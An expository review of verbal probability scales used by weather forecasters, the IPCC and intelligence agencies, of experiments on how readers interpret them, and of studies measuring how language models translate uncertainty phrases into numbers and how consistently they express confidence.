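The National Weather Service's scale is the oldest of the three discussed here and was already in the agency's operations manual in 1984. The agency's *ZFP Specifications* (2012), which set the rules for the software that writes zone forecasts, give "slight chance" for a 20% chance of rain, "chance" for 30–50% and "likely" for 60–70%. At 10% the forecast may say "slight chance" or omit the qualifier, and at 80% or above it has no qualifier.

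The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses seven phrases for probability, from "exceptionally unlikely" (less than 1%) to "virtually certain" (more than 99%). "Very unlikely" means less than 10%, "unlikely" less than 33%, "likely" more than 66%, and "very likely" more than 90%.

Intelligence agencies have a longer history with the problem. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, described an intelligence analyst's duty as deciding how likely an attack was and then drafting language that conveyed exactly that judgment. Kent proposed a scale for the purpose, but it left gaps between its ranges and did not rest on research into how readers understood the terms. The current American standard is in ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence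 agencies. It requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms and calls consistency in those terms critical to expressing uncertainty. One set has these bands:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scales conflict. A 60% chance is "likely" for a weather forecaster or an American intelligence analyst, but "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. British Defence Intelligence had a scale on which "very likely" meant 75–85% and "almost certain" meant more than 90%, so a 92% chance would be "almost certain" on that scale and "very likely" on the American one. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, point out that the British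 and American scales disagreed on every phrase, although the two countries are close allies. Each scale might make the people who use it consistent, but someone who reads reports from several organisations still has to remember which scale applies.

### Whether readers follow the scales

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability its authors intended, along with the lowest and highest probabilities it could mean. One group saw only the sentences. Another could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's scale. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each probability phrase, either the official one or a narrower one within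 it.

In the two groups without numbers in the text, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official range, compared with 41% when the text included numbers. Access to the scale helped only a little. A quarter of participants read "very likely" as less than 70% in a sentence about Northern Hemisphere temperatures, where it officially meant more than 90%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them, though the official limit was 10%.

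Readers also consistently took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the authors intended. Earlier laboratory work had found the same bias, in which people interpret a phrase as closer to 50% when someone else uses it than when they choose it themselves. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) replicated the result in 24 countries and 17 languages, and *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses. Printing the ranges beside the phrases raised the share of best estimates within the official bands from 27% to 40% and made the phrases' meanings more similar across languages.

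In the 2009 experiment, each participant interpreted a given phrase fairly consistently across sentences. This seems to conflict with the studies of base rates and severity, but all the sentences were about climate, and the researchers asked what the authors meant, not how likely the event was. One exception was that participants read "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about extremely hot and cold nights than in one about sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest this was because "most extreme hot nights" is vague, but acknowledge that the severity of the events could also explain it.

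Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ICD 203 with 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from American intelligence reports, two each for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the phrase was meant to convey. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. A control group saw only the words. The other three could also see the official numbers, one by clicking a link to the full table, one by hovering over the phrase, and one in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

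The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, the official range of 5–20% would overlap with it by 10 points out of a total span of 19, or 53%. This measure penalises precision. A reader who took the phrase to mean 8–12% would score only 4 ÷ 15, or 27%, despite agreeing entirely with the scale. The simpler count of best estimates inside the official range doesn't have this problem, and it gave the same winner:

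| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Mouse-over note | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over note did little partly because more than half of people didn't use them. In the group with the link, 47% opened the table, typically for two of the eight statements, and 46% of those with the note reported using it. Among people who did look at the numbers, overlap rose to 44% with the link and 49% with the note, still well below the result for brackets.

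The success of brackets doesn't show that the scale has given the words a new meaning, because a participant who sees "(05–20%)" in the sentence can answer without considering the phrase. Later in the same survey, Wintle and colleagues asked participants what each phrase meant to them personally. For the four phrases used in the experiment, the answers of people who had seen the official numbers did not differ significantly from those of the control group. The researchers ran this comparison to check that the earlier numbers had not biased the later answers. It is also relevant to Budescu and Wallsten's first condition, because brief exposure to the scale did not measurably change what the phrases ordinarily meant to people.

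Agreement with ICD 203 was much higher than agreement with the IPCC scale, even when the text gave no numbers. ICD 203's bands don't overlap, and they are wider near the ends, where readers have the most trouble. The subject may also matter. Participants in Wintle and colleagues' study gave "likely" an average of 73%, compared with 54% in Budescu and others' earlier study of climate sentences. The two studies used different people and different scales, so we can't attribute the 19-point gap to the subject alone.

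### Fitting the scale to the readers

If readers won't adopt the official meanings of probability phrases, an organisation can base its scale on the meanings readers already use. Ho and colleagues used American survey answers to find the boundaries at which people switch from one phrase to the next, then tested the resulting bands on people in Britain and Australia. Between 41% and 50% of participants' best estimates fell within the new bands, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's, although participants had access to the IPCC scale and not the new one. A second study found a similar advantage when the researchers built bands from the judgments of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested them on 27 British ones.

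The improvement has drawbacks. One version of the new climate scale put "likely" at 40–75% and "very likely" at 75–100%. An author could call something "likely" when it would probably not happen, and would have no phrase to separate an 80% chance from a 99% one. Wintle and colleagues warn that averaging over many people always pulls extreme phrases towards the middle, so organisations that deal with rare or nearly certain events may need to reserve some words for them. Budescu proposed that the IPCC redraw its bands to match ordinary usage, remove the overlaps and always print a range next to the phrase. Authors with better evidence could narrow that range, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)" when the default was 60–85%.

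### Whether writers follow the scales

These experiments tested whether readers understood the scales, not whether authors used each phrase for the same likelihood every time. The IPCC scale does not fully require that consistency. Its bands are open-ended, so "likely" covers everything above 66%, and two authors following the rules could describe the same 95% chance differently, one as "likely" and the other as "very likely".

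A definition also applies only to the products it was written for. In its *Graphical Hazardous Weather Outlook*, the National Weather Service office in Melbourne, Florida, multiplies the forecaster's confidence that a hazard will occur by the share of the area it is expected to cover. If both are 60%, the result is 36%, which the outlook labels "very high likelihood". The service's rain scale uses "chance" for a probability of about that size.

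Intelligence analysts choose their own words, and rules do not guarantee that they consult the ICD 203 table of probability words. An intelligence practitioner writing for The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, thought analysts were "quite unlikely" to take out the standard when writing, and defined that phrase as less than 30% of the time. The writer found the scale restrictive and recalled debates over "likely" versus "very likely" that would have made no difference to the customer. This is one person's impression. A systematic audit would have to compare the phrases in reports with the probabilities the analysts had in mind.

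One Canadian intelligence unit had analysts write numbers beside their probability words, which made it possible to compare the two. Between 2004 and 2011, its head of analysis, Barnes, promoted numbers from 0/10 to 10/10, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, especially the use of percentages, because they feared that readers would think the figures came from scientific measurement. Barnes reported that staff got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them.

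## What models say when asked directly about words and confidence

Researchers now give language models the two tasks that psychologists gave people, turning phrases into numbers and chances into phrases. Models suit repeated testing because a new session starts with no memory of the last one, whereas a person asked again what "probable" means may just repeat their earlier answer. Researchers have also asked models to rate their confidence in their own answers, then changed the format of the request, its wording or the conversation around it to see whether the rating changes.

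### Reading someone else's "probable"

Early tests found that models interpret uncertainty phrases much as people do. In *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023), GPT-4 and human participants assigned numbers to 23 phrases, in investment advice and in medical advice. GPT-4's numbers were at least as close to the participants' as the participants' were to one another, and the setting made little difference to either. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 17 phrases in English and Chinese. With some prompts, the models' numbers for "highly unlikely", "improbable" and "highly likely" did not vary, whereas people's did. That comparison favors the models, because much of the spread in human answers comes from differences between people.

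*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's own opinion of a claim affects how it interprets the uncertainty phrase used with it. The study gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. The sentences used 14 phrases and at first described things nobody could check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets. Each answer's score was the percentage of human answers that matched it, so if 30% of people answered 70 for "likely", a model that answered 70 would score 30. Always giving the most common human answer would average 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6, Google's Gemini 25.4 and GPT-4 24.4. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than individual people.

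The models did worse with claims they could judge as true or false, such as claims about the capital of Peru. They were still asked what the speaker believed, so the truth of the claim should not have mattered. But across the six best models, the average answer was 7.0 points lower when the claim was false, a much larger gap than people showed. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" and about 5.7 for "uncertain". If the 14 phrases count equally, "possible" accounts for about half of the average (49.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 3.5), so the bias on most other phrases was only a few points. The bias was larger in a second set of 400 statements from school science questions, where nine of the ten models had gaps of 5.9 to 17.3 points.

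The bias can also affect what a model writes. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". In its headline for the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. In its headline for the claim that early vaccination raises the chances of autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". ChatGPT reported the same word at two different strengths, though many readers would welcome the second headline's caution.

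People make a similar mistake when they read the same snow forecast as more confident in December than in October. The models in this study are from 2024 or earlier. Larger and newer ones matched people's readings better, but every model agreed less with people when it could judge the claims.

### Eleven words in both directions

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested the words without any claims attached, so their results don't show whether newer models have lost the bias. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 words, ten times per word. The models largely put the words in the same order as people do, and gave numbers close to the human ones for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, they tended to give higher numbers than the human averages that Mosteller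 and Youtz collected. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If a model means a higher probability by "unlikely" than its readers do, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will think the risk is smaller than the model meant.

The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" were more symmetrical than people's. If the two words were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100. The human averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96.

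The researchers then asked for a short explanation along with each number. Most models' answers varied less from one try to the next, but answers differed more between models. Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave almost the same number every time for nearly every word, but their numbers for "possible" varied more once they had to explain them. Some people put "possible" near 0% and others near 50%, and Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining may lead a model to consider both meanings. Some smaller models misread the task. GPT-5.4 nano once rated "impossible" at 90% because it had reversed the scale.

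The most useful test for phrase consistency was a round trip, in which the researchers gave a model a number, asked for the word or short phrase that best described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. If a model turns 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its error is 3 points. Each model made 150 round trips, with at least five from each starting number. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.

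Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited vocabulary. If it uses only k evenly spaced numbers, each must cover a stretch of the scale 100/k wide. A random point in that stretch is on average a quarter of the width, or 25/k, from the middle. With nine numbers, the lowest possible average error is therefore about 2.8 points.

| Model | Average round-trip error | Values it came back to | Lowest possible error with that many values | Different phrases as a share of tries |
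|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 9 | 2.8 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 15 | 1.7 | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 | 12 | 2.1 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 14 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 20 | 1.3 | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 12 | 2.1 | 44% |

In the last column, a model scores 20% if it gives the same phrase in all five tries. GPT-5.4 came closest to having one stable value for each word. It chose nearly the same phrase every time, and its error was only 2.2 points above the lowest possible. GPT-5.5 changed phrases more often but came back closer to the starting number, so its alternatives were probably near-synonyms, which a consistent speaker can also use.

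GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose phrases about as consistently as GPT-5.5, but when asked what number a phrase meant, they often gave one far from the number they had used the phrase for. If a user asked one of these models what it means by "unlikely", the answer might not match how the model uses the word. Four small models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-5.4 nano, did worse than a model that always answered 50.

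The prompt offered "likely", "almost certain" and "unlikely" as examples, which may have made the models' choices more consistent. The words also came without a subject, a listener or an answer to qualify, any of which might change how a model uses them. The test shows that the larger models match words to levels of confidence fairly consistently when asked directly, but it can't show whether they use the words the same way when they answer a question about medicine or history.

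### Definitions and actual answers

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models with people. They pooled the values people gave to 115 phrases in earlier research, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted models to answer questions using phrases from the list. They fitted a number to each phrase that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right, rather than asking the models what the phrase meant.

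Suppose a phrase appears on its own in n answers, of which r are right. The fit looks for the value c that minimises

−r log c − (n − r) log(1 − c),

and the minimum is at c = r/n, the share of those answers that are right. So the fitted values are close to marker confidence, apart from an adjustment that pulls similar phrases towards each other.

On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's fitted value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and its value for "almost certain" was 0.677, compared with 0.920. Its value for "I think" was higher than people's, at 0.710 compared with 0.630. Duan and colleagues conclude that human phrase scales do not transfer directly to models.

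Some of these values look unreliable. GPT-4o's value for "likely" was 0.000, which taken literally means that answers containing the word were never right. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly 0.355. These values suggest that the fit had few examples of some phrases, since the researchers trained it on 300 questions from each set. The adjustment for similar phrases also compares strings of text, so it may treat "likely" and "unlikely" as similar because they share most of their letters.

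In the round-trip test, by contrast, GPT-4o had an average error of only 7 points, so it translates words into numbers and back quite coherently. Its answers can still be wrong far more often than their wording implies. It may misjudge its chances of being right, or it may stop using words for the numbers it assigned them, and a translation test can't detect either problem.

When Duan and colleagues used the human values to predict which answers were right, they still did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the score was 0.41 (0.5 is chance). Values fitted to GPT-4o's own answers raised the score to about 0.6.

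### A number, a label or a decision

If a model has one underlying level of confidence in an answer, different ways of asking for it should agree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, using six sets of 500 questions about facts and mathematics. They asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

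Before the experiment, the researchers set a target. Every pair of formats had to have a rank correlation of at least 0.60 (1 means the same order of confidence, and 0 no relation). All three pairs fell far short:

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points from answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. At 90% confidence, it can expect 0.7 points. The models gave a confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of those 13,121.

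These results are weak evidence that the models' words and numbers contradict each other. When almost nine in ten numbers are 90 or higher, they barely rank the questions, so they can't correlate strongly with anything. The choice to pass also depends on whether a small model understands the scoring. One of the five was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and it used essentially only two of the labels. The results do show that a high number from one of these models is a poor guide to which label it would choose or whether it would risk an answer.

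Ghosh and colleagues converted the labels to probabilities, corrected these for each set of questions, and compared them with agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 test questions, about 28% of which were answered correctly, the labels had the smaller calibration error, at 0.037 against 0.070. But sampling was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.147 against 0.171 for the labels. Giving every answer a 28% chance of being right would score about 0.202. So the labels carried some information, but much of their good calibration came from staying close to the average accuracy.

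Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found a wider gap between words and numbers in another small model, Qwen3-4B. They used short puzzles in which the clues either settled the answer or left it open. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it is not in the black one. When asked whether the stamp is in the yellow case, the model should be uncertain because the stamp could be in the white one. Across 300 open puzzles, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counted as certain.

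The 80% figure may overstate the problem. The model had to score its confidence in the answer to the yes/no question without stating the answer. A 5 might mean that the model was sure the stamp was in the yellow case, or that it was sure nobody could tell. The word format didn't have this ambiguity, because the model continued a sentence beginning with "The stamp" using a word such as "is" or "might".

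A second experiment suggests that the gap isn't only a matter of wording. The researchers identified 20 features, or patterns of activity inside the network, that pushed the model towards words like "might" and "could". They then tripled the strength of these features where the model had been wrongly certain. This changed 30 of 82 such replies to "I don't know", but brought only one of 241 scores below 5. In this model, hedging and abstaining seem to share an internal mechanism that has almost no influence on the score. Its score would therefore be a poor guide to whether it would have written "might".

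### The scale and the wording of the question

Larger models also give the same few numbers for most questions. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models for their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 more often than any other number and was right on 85% of those questions.

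Dai and Wang then changed the scale. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 if a model's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as well as its performance on the task allows, and 0 if they carry no information. All six models, and a seventh added for this comparison, did best on a scale from 0 to 20 and worst on a scale from 0 to 5. Moving from the usual scale to the 0 to 20 scale raised GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89.

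The 0–20 scale may have an advantage because it is less familiar, which could keep models from falling back on 95 or 100. Finer distinctions probably don't explain the advantage, because the scale has 21 steps, the same number as there are multiples of five between 0 and 100, and GPT-5.2 already gave a multiple of five 94% of the time. The weakness of the 0–5 scale may matter more for words, because many phrase scales have only five to seven steps. However, part of that weakness may come from how Dai and Wang measured high confidence. They counted ratings above 90% or 95% of the scale's range, and on scales of 0–5 and 0–10 only the top value clears either cut-off.

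Unusual scales showed how strong the habit is. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, models kept their answers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but GPT-5.2 chose one of them 58% of the time. Between 8.6% and 21.2% of the models' answers were well outside the 3 to 38 range.

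A prompt that asks for a number can also match numbers to phrases. In Kumaran's prompt, for example, a confidence of 70 means the model is "moderately confident". The model's number then partly reflects how it interprets that phrase.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, changing only the wording of the instructions for answering a question typically moved a model's stated confidence by just one or two points out of 100.

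Stated confidence may be steady partly because it responds to so little. The same study had 11 models answer each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. On a 100-point scale, stated confidence differed only 3 to 8 points more between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest group, depending on the set of questions. A model that gave two contradictory answers usually rated them almost equally, although at most one could be right. Such a model would still pass a test of consistency, as would one that called every answer "likely".

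A model's stated confidence also depends on when researchers ask for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compared the confidence models gave with their answers to the confidence they gave in a separate call afterwards. DeepSeek Flash was right on 91% of 99 trivia questions. Its confidence was well calibrated when given with the answer, but averaged only 78% when researchers asked later. Paraphrasing the later question, or asking for the probability of being wrong, moved the ratings by an average of 4 to 8 points. The effects had no consistent direction. One paraphrase made DeepSeek's ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while both changes made Claude Sonnet 5's worse. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the comparisons of accuracy are rough, but the ratings clearly moved. In ordinary writing, a model expresses uncertainty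 as it answers, so a number requested afterwards may not match the confidence its words stood for.

### When the user replies

In a conversation, a model's confidence should change when it learns something relevant. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested what happens when the user applies pressure, agrees or asks again without adding information. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, stated its confidence, and then received one of several follow-up messages. It answered 59.5% of the questions correctly before the follow-up.

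| Follow-up message | Change in stated confidence | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | −0.01 | 55.5% |
| Asks it to answer again and to keep its answer unless sure it was wrong | −0.10 | 57.0% |
| Says the answer is correct and asks for it again | −0.10 | 56.5% |
| Says the answer seems wrong, without offering another | −0.16 | 30.0% |
| Challenges the answer and gives a wrong one | −0.17 | 44.5% |
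| Challenges the answer and gives the right one | −0.15 | 84.5% |

The model's confidence fell by the same amount when the user agreed as when the user asked again. It fell by almost the same amount after a correct suggestion as after an incorrect one, although the correct suggestion raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and the incorrect one lowered it by 15. A model that used a fixed scale to turn these numbers into phrases would hedge more after each message, and readers could not tell from its wording which answers had improved.

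Tran attributes the decline mostly to the number of turns, but the shortest message also added a turn and hardly changed the confidence, so the wording of the follow-up seems to matter too. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence fell after all four main messages on all six sets of questions, but no other model family whose ratings Tran could trust showed this pattern. The confidence of Microsoft's Phi-4 rose after each of the four messages.

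Other measures of confidence conflicted in the same conversations. After the request to answer again, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 0.10, while a score based on the probability of the answer's words rose by 0.14. When the model was asked whether its answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" barely changed. Whether a more cautious phrase would be faithful at that point depends on which measure counts as the model's internal confidence. The measures also disagreed on four other models that Tran checked, though in a different pattern.

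*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why models can seem both stubborn and easily shaken. The study tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, using the fact that researchers can ask a model for its confidence without leaving it any memory of its first answer. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and so resisted changing it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed. Similarly, in a worked example in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, the model's confidence builds up as it keeps its first answer despite user feedback, then drops sharply once it switches to a wrong one.

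Both effects would make an uncertainty phrase depend on the history of the conversation as well as on the odds. A user who heard "probably" in the first reply and "almost certainly" in the third might think the model had found new evidence, when it had only repeated itself. Even when a model does receive more information, common methods of estimating its confidence do not reliably give higher scores, according to *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*.

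Asking a model how confident it is can also change its answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) measured how well models kept their answers under persuasion, with and without having to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. Asking for a score made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. With one persuasive strategy, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting persuasion fell by 29 to 49 points across three question sets. But one small Llama model resisted much better on one set when it had to give confidence scores. An experiment that asks for a number at every turn can therefore get different answers than one that lets the model choose its own words.

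## Which phrases models choose in their answers, subject by subject

A model that turns 75% into "likely" and "likely" back into 75% may still use the word for quite different odds when it answers a question about medicine or law. Two research teams tested this by giving models thousands of questions and collecting the uncertainty phrases in the answers. For each set of questions, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the phrases with the models' accuracy, and Liu and Cohan (2026) compared them with the models' internal confidence. Both teams found that a phrase's value changes a good deal from one set of questions to another, but they disagree about whether the phrases keep the same order from least to most confident.

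### Giving each phrase a value

Marker confidence is a phrase's record of being right. For a phrase W, a dataset D (a set of questions with known answers) and a model M, it is

Conf(W, D, M) = correct answers containing W ÷ all answers containing W.

Marker internal confidence averages the model's internal confidence, estimated from 20 repeated answers, over the S sentences that contain the phrase E:

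MIC(E, M, D) = (1 ÷ S) × the sum of conf(s) over those sentences.

Suppose a model uses "probably" in five answers to a medical exam, with internal confidence of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The marker internal confidence of "probably" on that exam is the average, 0.8. If three of the five answers are right, its marker confidence is 0.6, which is lower than 0.8 because the model would repeat some of its mistakes if asked again. Marker internal confidence helps assess faithfulness, and marker confidence helps assess calibration.

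Liu and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and small models from Meta and Mistral. Their seven datasets covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, medicine, case law and a mixed exam. The prompt told the model to begin with a letter or a yes or no, then add one phrase to show its confidence. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets ranging from facts about obscure people to science exams. Their prompt asked for a short, precisely hedged answer with at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. Both teams treated the absence of a phrase as a phrase of its own, and most of their comparisons include only phrases that a model used at least ten times.

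Limiting models to one phrase simplifies the analysis, because nobody has to decide how much doubt each half of "it's probably Brent, but I could be wrong" expresses. To check how artificial the limit was, Liu and Cohan removed it from the prompt for three models. The models still mostly averaged between 1.0 and 1.4 hedges per sentence, so the limit probably changed little. The instruction to hedge at all matters more, because it makes models add a phrase to answers they would otherwise state plainly.

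### Using a phrase's value on other questions

Someone who has learned how often a model is right when it says "likely" in one subject would want to rely on that in other subjects. Both teams simulated this by measuring how often answers with each phrase were correct on one group of questions, then testing those rates on new questions, first from the same dataset and then from the others.

Liu and colleagues measured the result as calibration error, the average gap between the accuracy the phrases predict and the accuracy the model achieves. Suppose a model's "likely" answers to medical questions are right 90% of the time and its "possibly" answers 60%. On 100 law questions, the model uses "likely" for 70 answers, of which 49 are right (70%), and "possibly" for 30, of which 15 are right (50%). The gaps are 20 points for "likely" and 10 for "possibly", so the error is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 =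 17 points.

Averaged over the seven models, the error was 8.2 points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on questions from other datasets. It rose for every model, from 4.8 to 10.4 for the largest Qwen2.5 and from 10.6 to 24.8 for the Mistral model. When Liu and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence as a number, the average error was 16.6 points. Words did better than numbers when the reader had a record of the same kind of question, and slightly worse otherwise. The first result makes words look better than they should, because the record contained thousands of marked answers and nobody corrected the numbers in the same way.

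Liu and Cohan measured the distance between a phrase's average internal confidence and the model's internal confidence in each new sentence that contained the phrase. This error would be above zero even if the average carried over perfectly, since individual sentences scatter around it, so the two teams' figures are not directly comparable. It was higher across datasets than within them for all 13 models, with an average of about 0.20 compared with 0.12:

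| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
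| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

(The last two columns concern the order of the phrases, which comes up below.)

Error can rise across datasets even if a model doesn't change its use of words. A model that says "likely" in every answer, and is right 60% of the time in history and 90% in medicine, would have an error close to zero within each subject but 30 points across the two. Liu and colleagues found that phrases' accuracy followed the model's overall accuracy on a dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since overall accuracy is the average accuracy of the phrases, weighted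 by how often the model uses each one.

Errors were larger on datasets that mix subjects, even when the new questions came from the same dataset. The average error was 16.0 points for the mixed exam and 14.4 for a set of varied yes/no questions, compared with 6.3 for medicine, 6.7 for mathematics and 9.5 for law. Liu and colleagues conclude that more diverse questions make a phrase's value harder to carry over. The yes/no set had only 229 test questions, so chance may have inflated its error.

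### One phrase in many subjects, many phrases in one

Both teams also measured spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If "likely" has a value of 0.6 in one dataset, 0.75 in a second and 0.9 in a third, the standard deviation is 0.12, the mean is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.16. They calculated it for each phrase across datasets, where a consistent speaker should have a low figure. They also calculated it for all phrases within one dataset, where a high figure means the phrases separate strong claims from weak ones.

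The average coefficient was higher for one phrase across datasets than for different phrases within a dataset, which is the wrong way round. The figures were 0.23 across datasets and 0.20 between phrases in the 2025 experiment, and 0.24 and 0.20 in the 2026 experiment. Of the 20 sets of results in the two studies, only Qwen3-32B's had phrases that differed from one another more than they shifted between datasets, and only by 0.17 to 0.16. For most of these models, a reader would learn at least as much about the answer from the dataset the question came from as from the phrase the model used.

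Many of the apparent differences in accuracy between phrases were noise, but the shift between datasets was real. Liu and colleagues put the margin of error for a phrase with ten uses at about 23 points. When they kept only phrases with at least 100 uses, the spread between phrases fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but the spread across datasets stayed at 0.24.

Liu and Cohan's figures for Qwen3-32B show how large the shift can be. SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen to be difficult, PopQA covers people and works that are often obscure, MMLU is a broad exam, and SciQ contains school science questions.

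| Phrase | SimpleQA | PopQA | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Qwen3-32B was much more confident in its answer when it wrote "possibly" about school science than when it wrote "likely" about an obscure film director. A user who relied on the words alone would double-check the science answer instead of the less certain one about the director. Within SimpleQA, the model was slightly more confident in answers with "might" than in answers with "likely".

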